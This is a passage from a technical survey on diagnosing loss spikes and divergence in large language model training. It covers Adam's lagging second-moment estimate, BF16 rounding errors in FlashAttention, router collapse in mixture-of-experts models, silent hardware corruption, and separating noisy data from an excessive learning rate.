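|---|---|---|
| Gradients before the spike | Fall faster than the estimate | Tiny but steady |
| Squared gradient divided by the estimate | Well below 1 | Near 1 |
| Why the step does harm | Too large for the curvature | Many parameters move at once in a poor direction |
| Role of $\beta_2$ | A lower value reduces spikes | Spikes occurred at 0.95 |

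The accounts are compatible, since either failure could occur in a run. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the lag is short and Molybog and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible, provided that some layer's gradients are close to $\epsilon$. The accounts suggest different changes to $\epsilon$. Raising it to 0.1 suppressed a spike in one of the small networks in the 2025 study, whereas a layer that has stalled because its gradients are below $\epsilon$ needs a smaller value to keep updating.

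### Spikes when the batch grows

A sudden change in the training recipe can test whether the second-moment estimate is lagging. The *COPUS* system increases the batch size during training, at most doubling it each time, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor of increase. In models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the loss sometimes spiked at these changes. The paper attributes the spikes to the second-moment estimate, which still reflects the old gradients and so makes the steps temporarily too large.

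This explanation is doubtful. A larger batch averages out more noise, so gradients normally get smaller. The outdated estimate would then be too large and make the steps too small. Doubling the batch also immediately raises the learning rate by 41%, which lowers the limit of $38/\eta$ by 29%. For a model already near the edge of stability, that could cause a spike without any lag.

*COPUS* does not report the second-moment estimates at these moments, so we can't tell whether a lagging estimate caused its spikes. A team could separate the two effects by changing the batch size and the learning rate a few hundred steps apart.

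### What to log

The most direct check compares each group's gradients with their second-moment estimates:

$$R_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_{t,i}^2}{\hat v_{t-1,i}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters in the group and $g$ is the gradient that Adam receives, after any clipping. $R_t$ is about 1 when the gradients have their usual size. If the second-moment estimate lags, $R_t$ should fall well below 1 in some layers and then jump as the spike begins. In the 10-million-parameter transformer, $R_t$ would have been about 0.05 before the spikes.

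As in SPAM's test, the ratio uses the second-moment estimate from before the current step, because including the new gradient would cap it. In embeddings, a rare token can go hundreds of steps without a gradient and then produce a huge ratio when it next appears. Dividing the group's total squared gradient by its total second-moment estimate is less sensitive to such entries.

$R_t$ also distinguishes this failure from harmless drift. If a layer's gradient norm halves over 10,000 steps, the second moment follows closely even with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and $R_t$ falls only to about 0.93.

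Another useful quantity is the update RMS, the root mean square of $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ over a group. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it is about 0.23 when gradients are independent noise and 1 when they are constant. Values well above 1 mean that recent gradients are much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$. In Molybog and colleagues' account, the update RMS of a stalled layer is near zero before the spike and then jumps, while $r$ is already close to 1 or −1.

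The total second-moment estimate of each group is also worth plotting on a logarithmic scale. If it falls in a straight line, halving every 693 steps when $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the current gradients are contributing almost nothing to it.

Measuring the curvature takes more computation. $\lambda_{\mathrm{grad}}$ needs one product of the second-derivative matrix with the gradient, and the largest eigenvalue typically needs 5 to 10 such products. According to the 2025 study, this is demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters. Farid adds that the usual method can underestimate the largest eigenvalue when several are nearly equal. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* proposes a measure that takes less computation, needing fewer than 10 forward passes once the update direction is known. A team could use it on saved checkpoints from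 just before a spike.

### Rerunning with a lower $\beta_2$

If $R_t$ suggests a lag, the team can resume training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the original $\beta_2$ and once with a lower value such as 0.95. Fewer spikes with the lower value, ideally across several pairs of runs, would support the diagnosis.

The checkpoint should come from before the layer's gradients began to shrink. If they have already fallen to 5% of $\sqrt{\hat v}$, then with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ the denominator would fall nearly to their level within about 160 steps, raising the layer's effective learning rate about nineteenfold. This increase could cause the kind of spike that the change was meant to prevent. The 2025 study avoided this problem by retraining from the start.

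Lowering $\beta_2$ also makes the second-moment estimate noisier, because it averages over fewer steps. In Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers, lower values led to sharper solutions and worse performance on new data. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) proposes matching the second moment's memory to the curvature by setting it to about $1/\sqrt{\eta h}$ steps, where $h$ measures curvature relative to gradient size. If $\eta h$ is 0.0025, the memory should be about 20 steps, which corresponds to $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

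If the run already uses $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $R_t$ stays near 1 until the spike begins, lowering $\beta_2$ further is unlikely to help. The team should then check whether any layer's gradients are close to $\epsilon$ before looking for a cause outside the optimizer.

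## Checking for low-precision attention errors and expert-router collapse

Some faults alter a model's weights for thousands of steps before the loss or the global gradient norm changes noticeably. They include rounding errors in attention's backward pass, routers that commit each token to a single expert, and defective hardware. To find them, a team has to inspect the affected module or recompute part of a training step more accurately.

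### Where rounding enters FlashAttention's backward pass

FlashAttention's forward pass saves each token's output $o_i$, usually in BF16, and the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The backward pass then recomputes the weights $a_{ij}$ in small blocks. With $g_i$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to $o_i$, it computes the gradient of each attention logit as

$$s_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(g_i\cdot v_j - \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i = g_i\cdot o_i$$

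and multiplies by the keys to get the query gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_j s_{ij}\,k_j$$

Rounding introduces errors at two points. The saved output $o_i$ contains rounding errors, which carry over into $\delta_i$. The kernel then rounds every $s_{ij}$ to BF16 before multiplying it by the keys.

If $\delta_i$ is too large by $e_i$, every $s_{ij}$ is too small by $a_{ij}e_i$, and the query gradient changes by

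$$-\frac{e_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\bar k_i, \qquad \bar k_i = \sum_j a_{ij}k_j$$

A single wrong number therefore shifts the query gradient along the attention-weighted mean key $\bar k_i$. The error doesn't affect the loss at that step, because the backward pass runs after the loss calculation.

### Why a biased error builds up

Errors with a consistent direction build up faster over many steps than errors in random directions, which mostly cancel. Suppose each step adds an error with a constant part $b$ and a random part of typical size $\sigma$. After $n$ steps, the constant parts total $bn$, while the random parts total only about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because their variances add and the typical size is the square root of the variance.

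With $b = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bias is hard to see at first. After 100 steps, the bias has contributed 5 and the random part about 10. The two are equal at 20 after 400 steps, and after 10,000 steps the bias has contributed 500 and the random part about 100.

In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability*, Huang and colleagues prove the same result for matrices. If each error matrix is a fixed average $M$ plus independent fluctuations, the sum after $n$ terms is

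$$nM + O(\sqrt{n})$$

If $M$ spans only a few directions, the accumulated error will eventually concentrate in those directions. The proof covers a plain sum of errors, but AdamW rescales gradients before applying them, so the result describes the expected pattern of the weight change, not its exact size.

### Qiu and Yao's GPT-2 failure

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced such a build-up to a single rounding step. A 12-layer GPT-2 model with FlashAttention in BF16 trained normally for several thousand steps before its loss exploded, despite gradient clipping at 1.0. Users of nanoGPT, a small open-source training codebase, had reported this failure for over two years. Qiu and Yao recorded the batches from a failing run, replayed them in the same order, and changed one part of the calculation at a time.

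| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence at once instead of in blocks | Failed |
| Use FlashAttention in layer 2 only | Failed |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 only | Stable |
| Compute $\delta$ from the attention weights instead of the saved output | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute the output in FP32 for six heads only | Stable |
| Use FP32 only to multiply the unnormalised weights by the values | Stable |

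These substitutions trace the fault to the saved output of a few heads in one layer and rule out FlashAttention's block-by-block processing as the cause.

The rounding bias arises when several tokens tie for the largest logit. The softmax code subtracts that logit before exponentiating, so each tied token gets an unnormalised weight of exactly 1 and its value enters the sum unscaled. If two such values lie between −2 and −4, their sum lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 numbers are twice as far apart. About half of these sums therefore fall exactly midway between two representable numbers.

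Rounding normally sends midpoints up about as often as down, but here other tokens add tiny negative amounts that push the sum just past the midpoint, so it rounds away from zero. In the paper's example, −4.704 becomes −4.719.

The values in the affected features were mostly negative, so the outputs were too negative. The gradient $g_i$ also tended to be negative there, which made the error in $\delta_i$ positive. Qiu and Yao summed this error from step 6,580 to step 6,680, shortly before the failure, and the running total was consistently positive. The mean keys and the layer's inputs were similar across tokens and steps, so the errors kept pushing the query matrix in the same direction.

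Qiu and Yao identified the faulty heads by tracking the spectral norm of each head's query matrix instead of the gradient norm. The number of tied maxima also started rising before the loss exploded.

If the largest logit $r$ is positive and tied, the fix makes the softmax code subtract $\beta r$ instead of $r$, with $\beta$ between 2 and 8, so no weight equals exactly 1. This leaves attention unchanged in exact arithmetic, so it affects only rounding. With $\beta = 2$, a small GPT-2 model trained stably for 600,000 steps with both AdamW and Muon, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

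The fix can fail when logits are large. When Junlin Chen and colleagues tried the released code in their 450-million-parameter model, training spiked after about 6 billion tokens and then stalled at a loss of about 2.3. Subtracting $2r$ leaves every unnormalised weight at $e^{-r}$ or less. For $r = 100$ this is about $4\times10^{-44}$, below the range in which FP32 keeps full precision.

### The gradient norm in the FlashAttention-3 run

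*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* records in detail how a rounding fault appears in the gradient norm. Besides the failing FlashAttention-3 run and the FP32 run, Chen and colleagues trained the same model with three possible remedies. All the runs used the same seed and data order. The table gives the gradient norm before clipping.

| Tokens (billions) | FlashAttention-3 | Key smoothing | Repaired forward pass | GProj | FP32 attention |
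|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 23.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 29.4 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 33.6 | 376 | 7.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 41.9 | 71 | 139 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 50.0 | 39 | 287 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Final loss | 1.866 | 1.903 | 1.679 | 1.665 | 1.665 |

The global gradient norm gave little warning. When it reached 3.9, the loss was already 0.14 nats above the FP32 run's. At 23.1 billion tokens the norm was the same in both runs, although typical attention logits in layers 5 and 11 of the FlashAttention-3 run had passed 5,000. By then, FlashAttention-3's error in the layer 11 query gradient was 4.5 times the size of the true gradient.

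### Recomputing the backward pass

Large logits can produce large gradients without any rounding error, so the researchers tested which was the cause. They froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and computed its gradient on eight documents, then repeated the calculation using FP32 arithmetic only in the attention backward pass of layers 5 and 11. The loss and every attention output were identical to the last bit, but the median gradient norm fell from 5,354 to 18, so over 99% of the measured norm was numerical error.

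The test also worked earlier, at 27.3 billion tokens, before the logged training norm had reached 10. It reduced the norm on these documents from 37 to 2.3.

The test can also rule out the attention kernel as the cause of instability. In a control experiment, the researchers made ordinary 102-million-parameter transformers unstable by training them at four times their base learning rate. At one peak the gradient norm was 4,914, and recomputing every attention backward pass in FP32 gave 4,989. Low-precision error therefore did not cause the large gradient, and a more precise kernel would not have helped.

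For a team that suspects its attention kernel, the most useful check is probably to compare the kernel's gradients with those from a slower reference implementation, using one saved checkpoint and a few documents. The reference shouldn't be another fused BF16 kernel. On inputs from the affected layers, FlashAttention-2 made the same errors as FlashAttention-3, and fused kernels from cuDNN and PyTorch still had median query-gradient errors about twice the size of the true gradient. PyTorch's unfused implementation had errors below 0.4%.

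### The sum that should be zero

One source of the error is a shortcut in the forward pass, which saves an instruction by scaling each logit and subtracting the maximum in a single rounded operation. As a result, the largest logit doesn't always map exactly to zero, which corrupts the saved output and hence $\delta_i$. PyTorch developers had already traced invalid numbers to this shortcut in 2024. FlashAttention-2 gained an option to avoid it, which is off by default, but FlashAttention-3 did not.

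Subtracting before scaling is the forward repair that stopped the thousandfold growth. On inputs from the affected layers, it left a median query-gradient error of 219% of the true gradient. This remaining error came from rounding $s_{ij}$. In exact arithmetic, these values sum to zero for each query:

$$\sum_j s_{ij} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,g_i\cdot v_j - \delta_i\sum_j a_{ij} = \delta_i - \delta_i = 0$$

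Adding the same vector to every key therefore leaves the query gradient unchanged. But if rounding leaves a small sum $\rho_i$, the query gradient gains an extra term:

$$\frac{\rho_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\bar k_i$$

The paper shows this with four keys whose first coordinates are all 65,536. The exact logit gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. BF16 rounds 1.0029 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so their sum becomes −0.0029. With a scale of $1/8$, the first coordinate of the query gradient is −24 instead of 0.

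The size of this leak depends on how long the mean key is compared with the differences between keys. With two keys, it can reach

$$\frac{2}{256}\cdot\frac{\|\bar k\|}{\|k_1-k_2\|}$$

times the true gradient. If the mean key is 1,000 times longer than the difference, the leak can be about eight times the true gradient. Keys grew long late in this run, which explains why the fault appeared so late.

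GProj, the researchers' fix, restores the zero sum. If $\tilde s_{ij}$ and $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the rounded logit gradients and attention weights, it replaces

$$\tilde s_{ij} \;\rightarrow\; \tilde s_{ij} - \frac{\sum_{\ell}\tilde s_{i\ell}}{\sum_{\ell}\tilde a_{i\ell}}\;\tilde a_{ij}$$

Combined with the repaired forward pass, this cut the median query-gradient error from 219% to 0.34%, about the same as FP32 attention. It increased training step time by 4.7%, compared with 33% for the fastest FP32 version. Key smoothing, which subtracts the average key before attention, shortens the mean key but does not restore the zero sum. It delayed the growth by about 3 billion tokens.

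### When rounding causes logit growth

The comparison also makes large attention logits harder to diagnose. The GProj run and the run with only the forward pass repaired differed only in their backward passes. At 33.6 billion tokens, typical logits in layers 5 and 11 were 7 to 8 with GProj and between 39,000 and 49,000 with only the forward repair. The rounding error therefore drove the logits up, and the longer keys then enlarged the error. In such a run, limiting the logits with a method such as QK-Clip would control their growth without correcting the gradients.

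The run in which only the forward pass was repaired had an ordinary gradient norm throughout, and its final loss was 0.014 nats higher than the FP32 run's. Someone monitoring the loss and gradient norm would not have noticed a problem.

It is unclear how often this happens in other models. This model had neither QK-norm nor weight decay, both of which would probably have kept its keys shorter. It also used an unusual design in which each layer reads a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs. Each variant ran once. The 102-million-parameter control models had a more standard design, and their attention gradients stayed close to the FP32 reference at the base learning rate.

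### Monitoring the spectrum of weight updates

Huang and colleagues turn the build-up of biased errors into a warning signal. If rounding keeps pushing a matrix in the same few directions, its recent changes should be concentrated in those directions. They take the change over 500 steps,

$$\Delta W = W_t - W_{t-500}$$

and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which form the update spectrum. Two numbers summarise how evenly the change is spread:

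$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

The paper calls the effective rank the "singular spectrum." With ten equal singular values, the stable rank and the effective rank are both 10. If one singular value is ten times as large as each of the other nine, the stable rank is 1.09 and the effective rank is 1.59.

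The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token. Each of its 28 layers had 128 experts and routed every token to six of them. To imitate rounding faults, they truncated $o_i$ and $g_i$ in attention's backward pass, keeping two, one or zero binary digits after the leading 1, where BF16 normally keeps seven. With zero digits, every number shrinks to the nearest power of two below it, so 3.9 becomes 2.

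In the zero-digit run, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, was still improving. But the update spectrum had already changed, with the stable rank of the attention updates at 51% of its value in a healthy run and their effective rank at 87%.

The size of the updates was 104% of the healthy value, so it did not help diagnose the problem. The stable and effective ranks of the weights were still 96% and 97% of their healthy values, because the initial random values dominate the weights and hide recent changes.

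The researchers also examined the change in the query-key product $W_qW_k^\top$. To first order, this change is

$$\Delta W_q\,W_k^\top + W_q\,\Delta W_k^\top$$

At step 35,000, this version was more sensitive to the milder faults than the separate matrices were. In the one-digit run, its effective rank was 25.8% below the healthy value, compared with 16.6% for the separate matrices, and the loss began to rise at about step 36,000. In the two-digit run, its effective rank was 9.9% below the healthy value, compared with 3.5% for the separate matrices, and the paper marks no rise in the loss. A drop in effective rank can therefore reveal a fault that has not yet harmed training and may never harm it.

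The calculation takes little compute because each head's product has few non-zero singular values. For a matrix of width 4,000, a compact method took 0.12 seconds on one accelerator, versus 3.6 seconds for the full calculation.

The main obstacle is that a team training a large model has no healthy run to compare with. Healthy updates can also have a low rank, so no fixed threshold would work. In the healthy run, the effective rank rose and then levelled off, so a sustained fall would be suspicious. Comparing layers within one run might also help, since the natural faults in the two FlashAttention studies began in one or two layers. This is untested. The evidence comes from a single model size, and the injected errors were much cruder than real BF16 rounding.

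### Routing entropy

A mixture-of-experts router can fail just as quietly. Huang and colleagues monitor the probabilities that the router gives to all $n$ experts before it selects the top few. With $r_e$ as the score of expert $e$ for token $x$, the per-token routing entropy is

$$H(x) = -\sum_{e=1}^{n} p_e\log p_e, \qquad p_e = \frac{e^{r_e}}{\sum_{e'=1}^{n}e^{r_{e'}}}$$

With 128 experts, the entropy of the router's probabilities is 4.85 nats if each expert has the same probability. If one expert gets 99% and the rest share 1%, the entropy is about 0.10 nats. The router still sends the token to six experts, but five of them contribute almost nothing. As in attention, a saturated softmax also passes back very little gradient, which makes it hard for training to change the router's choice.

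Counting the tokens that each expert receives can miss this problem. If the router assigns each of 128 tokens to a different expert with probability 1, the load is perfectly balanced but every token's routing entropy is zero.

### Why router similarity can mislead

The similarity between the router's weight vectors, which some teams track instead to detect redundant experts, can rise without any change in routing. For example, in a two-expert router, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding $(3,3)$ to both gives $(4,3)$ and $(3,4)$, with a similarity of 0.96. This changes each token's two scores by the same amount, so the softmax and the choice of expert stay the same.

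Finished models also vary widely in both measures. The table gives averages across layers for four of the models that Huang and colleagues tested on 64 prompts.

| Model | Similarity of router vectors | Entropy, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 94.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.16 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | 0.18 | 49.3% |

The first two models have the same entropy despite very different similarities. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's entropy (last row) falls steeply in its deeper layers, and the researchers don't know whether this is by design or a side effect of training. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't prove collapse, and a fall in entropy during a run is more informative.

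### How learning rate and batch size affect routing

The gap between the scores of the leading expert and a competitor determines how concentrated the routing is. For plain gradient descent, Huang and colleagues derive the average change in this gap at one step:

$$\eta\,(\gamma - \lambda\beta)$$

Here $\gamma$ is how strongly the language-modelling loss favours the leading expert. The balancing loss, an extra penalty on uneven expert use, opposes this with strength $\beta$ and coefficient $\lambda$. If the net effect favours the leading expert, a higher learning rate widens the gap faster. The change in the gap also has a random part with variance of about $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ for batch size $B$, so cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 makes the typical random change four times larger.

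The experiments mostly fit this account. Without a balancing loss, higher learning rates led to earlier and deeper falls in entropy. With a balancing-loss coefficient of 0.001, the same pattern held for the first 1,000 steps, and then several runs recovered. At a learning rate of 0.05, entropy stayed low despite the balancing loss.

Smaller batches made recovery less likely. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs with batch sizes of 96 and 384 recovered to similar levels, while the run with a batch size of 24 stayed lower for longer. At 0.01, only the run with a batch size of 384 recovered.

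This supports entropy as a measure of routing concentration, but is weaker evidence for its value as an early warning. The researchers report how far the attention monitor led the loss, but give no lead time for routing entropy. Very high learning rates also disturb other parts of a model, so the router may not be what makes those runs fail.

### Does each monitor respond to its own module?

A monitor helps diagnosis only if it doesn't also react to faults elsewhere in the model. Huang and colleagues tested this for both attention and routing faults. In the zero-digit attention run at step 15,000, the effective rank of the query-key change was about 13% below the healthy value, while routing entropy differed from its healthy value by less than 0.6%.

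They then compared runs with and without the balancing loss, at learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.0001. Routing entropy differed by about 16% over training, and the attention measure by less than 2%.

Both results suggest that the monitors can help locate a fault. But the balancing test used only low learning rates. A learning rate that is too high could well change both measures, and a fault that persists long enough may spread to other modules.

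### Hardware that silently corrupts gradients

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns an incorrect result without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong results. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, using software that gives identical results on every run on healthy hardware. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's norm. An error of that size at right angles to the gradient changes its norm by only 0.13%.

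During pretraining, the losses on the faulty machines were nearly identical to those on the healthy one, but the weights drifted apart. This drift is not necessarily harmful. It was similarly fast on most machines, although some made errors far more often than others, which suggests that even tiny errors can cause it. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, most faulty machines reached about the same accuracy as the healthy one. However, a few runs had loss spikes, and one spike near the end left a model with zero accuracy on its test.

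Injected faults can be much more visible. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during matrix multiplications in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a 60-million-parameter model, some faults in the backward pass raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Faults in the forward pass did not produce such spikes, but some made the largest attention logit jump abruptly, whereas growth caused by training is smooth.

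They also found that gradient clipping erases the whole gradient if the gradient norm overflows to infinity while the individual entries remain finite, because the clipping factor $c/\|g\|$ becomes zero. AdamW then moves the parameters using only its momentum. A log of norms after clipping would show zero at that step.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared where faults do lasting damage in two models of about 130 million parameters. Errors injected into values and feed-forward outputs caused larger immediate changes in the loss, which then faded. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in the backward pass did similar damage wherever they occurred. Both studies injected faults at far higher rates than occur in practice.

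Recomputation is the most direct way to detect such faults. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the update RMS, taking the gradient norm into account, and repeat any suspicious step. This restored the loss to its fault-free level in all three model sizes and slowed training by about 1%, but they did not inject a fault into the repeated step. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) focuses on permanent defects, which can corrupt calculations over long periods or only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. Such a defect could also spoil the repeated step, so the repeat should run on a different machine.

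Ma and colleagues suggest keeping one spare copy of the model to repeat the work of a different group of chips at each step, then comparing the two sets of gradients. This could catch small errors that never cause a jump in the update RMS.

Repeating a step on another machine also helps distinguish defective hardware from a rounding fault. A rounding fault comes from the kernel, so it should reappear on healthy hardware. Qiu and Yao got consistent results on two kinds of Nvidia GPU and a Huawei accelerator. If an error disappears on a second machine of the same type, that suggests the first machine is defective. This comparison is only reliable if both runs use deterministic kernels, because FlashAttention's usual backward pass isn't exactly repeatable.

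## Telling noisy data from too high a learning rate

A run can also fail with sound hardware and correct gradients if its training text contains too much junk or its learning rate is too high. These causes are easy to confuse because attention logits grow before the divergence in both cases, but they need different fixes. Lowering the learning rate is quick to do but slows learning, while cleaning the data can mean reprocessing trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the two causes under controlled conditions.

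### Adding noise to clean text

Web text contains strings with no linguistic structure, such as the hash codes in software changelogs. Zhang and colleagues judged it infeasible to collect enough real examples, so they added random tokens to a clean subset of the training data for Meta's Llama 4. They drew each random token uniformly from a fixed list, the noise vocabulary. The noise share $\alpha$ is the fraction of all training tokens that are noise.

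They added the noise in two ways. Insertion keeps the original text and places noise tokens between its tokens. A document of $n$ tokens then receives

$$\frac{n\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

noise tokens. With $\alpha = 0.55$, a document of 1,000 tokens gains about 1,222 and more than doubles in length. Overwriting replaces each token with probability $\alpha$, so the same document stays at 1,000 tokens and about 450 of the originals survive.

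The models had 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and followed the Llama 3 design, without QK-norm. Each run lasted up to 20,000 steps, or about 5.2 billion tokens. For every model size, another 20 runs with different seeds used clean text and the same settings, and none diverged. The noise therefore raised the divergence rate, although 20 clean runs can't rule out a small background risk. A setting with a true divergence rate of 14% would still produce 20 stable runs about 5% of the time.

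### Which noise does harm

The researchers first fixed the noise share at 55% in a model of 540 million parameters and varied the noise vocabulary from 5 tokens to all 200,000. Smaller vocabularies caused more divergences even though their noise is easier to predict, so unpredictability alone can't explain the harm. A perfect model's average loss on tokens drawn uniformly from a list of $k$ is $\log k$, which is 1.6 nats for 5 tokens and 12.2 nats for 200,000.

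The choice of noise tokens had little effect on the divergence rate. Zhang and colleagues tried different sets of five, from tokens that never occur in the clean text to tokens that each occur about 12 million times, and found a correlation of only 0.125 between token frequency and divergence rate. This may be because the noise share was so high. When 55% of the training text is noise, each of the five tokens makes up 11% of the text, so nearly all its occurrences are noise even if it is common in ordinary writing.

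Insertion caused more divergences than overwriting. The paper does not explain this or the effect of vocabulary size. One guess is that attention benefits more from separating text from noise when the text is intact and the noise is easy to recognise, and that this makes the queries and keys grow.

For the remaining experiments, the researchers used the most harmful combination, insertion with five noise tokens. Models diverged more often when they were larger or had more noise, and depth mattered much more than width. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect. Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers made it far less stable, even though its size only rose from 1.1 to 2.5 billion parameters.

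With only 5% noise, the 35-layer model diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%). This result should most concern a team with a large, deep model, but the sample is small. If noise made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that three divergences among the 40 clean and noisy runs all fell in the noisy group. The steady rise in divergences with the share of noise, across all model sizes, is better evidence that noise matters.

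Mixture-of-experts models diverged about as often as dense models with the same number of active parameters. Noise did not appear to destabilize the experts that received more of it. In a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, experts received different shares of the noise, but an expert's share had almost no correlation with the size of its outputs (−0.009 on average across layers).

### The logit thresholds

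To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 seeds at each of several noise shares with a fixed learning rate, and 20 at each of several higher learning rates on clean text. They chose the ranges so that both groups diverged about equally often. They then recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, about when the earliest divergence occurred. The table shows results for the 540-million-parameter model.

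| | Too high a learning rate | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise share | 0% | 30% to 70% |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0325 to 0.0525 | 0.0185 |
| Largest logit at step 1,000 in unstable settings | Above about 4,000 | Above about 1,800, never above 4,000 |
| Size of the parameters (RMS) | Larger, and rises with the learning rate | Smaller, and does not rise with noise |

No run diverged at 30% noise. At 70%, all 20 runs diverged, but their logits stayed below 4,000. The same two thresholds held in dense models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters and in the mixture-of-experts model.

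The resulting rule applies to a run that has already diverged. If the run's largest logit at step 1,000 was between 1,800 and 4,000, noisy data is the more likely cause. If it was above 4,000, too high a learning rate is more likely. A run with logits well below 1,800 matches neither pattern, and the team should look for another cause.

The rule is much weaker as a forecast. Zhang and colleagues' thresholds identify unstable settings, which they define as those where at least one of 20 seeds diverges. In an unstable high-learning-rate setting, every run that diverged had passed a logit of 4,000, but so had some runs that stayed stable. A team usually has only one run, and a logit of 5,000 at step 1,000 would indicate that its recipe is risky but not whether this run will fail. A logit of 2,500 in a healthy run is even less informative, because it could come from noisy data that may cause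 a divergence or from clean data with a high but safe learning rate.

### Parameter norms and gradients

The difference in parameter norms is real but less useful than it looks. AdamW's steps are proportional to the learning rate, so a higher rate tends to produce larger weights whether or not the run is about to fail. The high-learning-rate runs had peak rates 1.8 to 2.8 times that of the noisy runs, which could account for much of the gap. A team already knows its learning rate but needs to find out whether it is too high. The parameter norm helps with that only if the team has a stable run of the same model to compare with.

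Zhang and colleagues also plot the gradient RMS for all four models, but they state their diagnosis in terms of attention logits and parameter norms. They propose no rule or threshold based on gradient RMS for telling noisy data from too high a learning rate. Within one model, the gradient RMS is the gradient norm divided by a constant, so their study gives no threshold for the gradient norm either.

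A gap in gradient size between the two groups would be hard to interpret. When a matrix's output is normalised, its gradient shrinks as its weights grow, so runs with a higher learning rate and larger weights could have smaller gradients in those matrices even if none of them diverged.

### How far the thresholds transfer

The thresholds depend heavily on when the measurement is made. Wortsman and colleagues' threshold for too high a learning rate was 10,000 at step 2,000, and Zhang and colleagues expected theirs to be lower because they measured earlier in a shorter run with a shorter warmup. The two studies' thresholds for this same cause differ by a factor of 2.5, which is more than the factor of 2.2 between noisy data and too high a learning rate. A team that borrows the thresholds without matching the schedule could therefore easily blame the wrong cause.

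At step 1,000 the learning rate was also only halfway through its 2,000-step warmup. The largest K2-Horizon model had a 4,500-step warmup, and its worst trouble came near step 200,000. Nobody knows what the thresholds would be that late in training.

The rule does not apply to models with QK-norm. With Zhang and colleagues' 128-dimensional heads, QK-norm would limit the logits to 11.3 before any learned gain, so they could never approach 1,800. When the researchers added QK-norm, no run diverged at any noise share, including the 70% at which every run had failed without it. If a run with working QK-norm diverges, noise acting through attention logits is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

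The success of QK-norm also raises doubts about the claim that the two failures are "mechanistically distinct". QK-norm prevented divergence both in the noisy runs and in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, and in both cases the logits had grown because queries and keys got longer, not because they aligned more closely. The two failures seem to share most of their mechanism but differ in how large the logits get before training breaks down. The paper does not explain this difference.

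Noisy data and too high a learning rate can occur together, but Zhang and colleagues raised only one at a time. If a real run had some noise and a rather high learning rate, its logits might pass 4,000, and someone applying the rule would blame only the learning rate. A lower learning rate might also rescue a run on noisy data, but the experiments did not test this.

The test conditions were also extreme. The thresholds come from data that was 30% to 70% noise, far more than a team would knowingly leave in a filtered corpus. The researchers scaled learning rates with µParam, which in its standard form would reduce a rate of 0.0185 to about 0.0046 for most matrices of the 540-million-parameter model. That is still about 33 times the peak rate of the largest K2-Horizon model.

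Other faults can produce large logits. In the FlashAttention-3 run, typical logits in two layers passed 5,000 because of rounding errors in the backward pass. The rule only distinguishes noisy data from too high a learning rate, so a team should check for numerical faults before applying it.

Given these limits, the thresholds are best treated as a demonstration that the two causes can be separated. To use the method, a team would need to find its own thresholds by training small copies of its model with its own warmup, some with added noise and some with raised learning rates. If the team suspects noise, Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data, or using QK-norm if cleaning is impossible. Cleaning also helps runs that stay stable, because more noise meant a higher loss on the clean tokens in those runs too.

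### Why an earlier study found little harm

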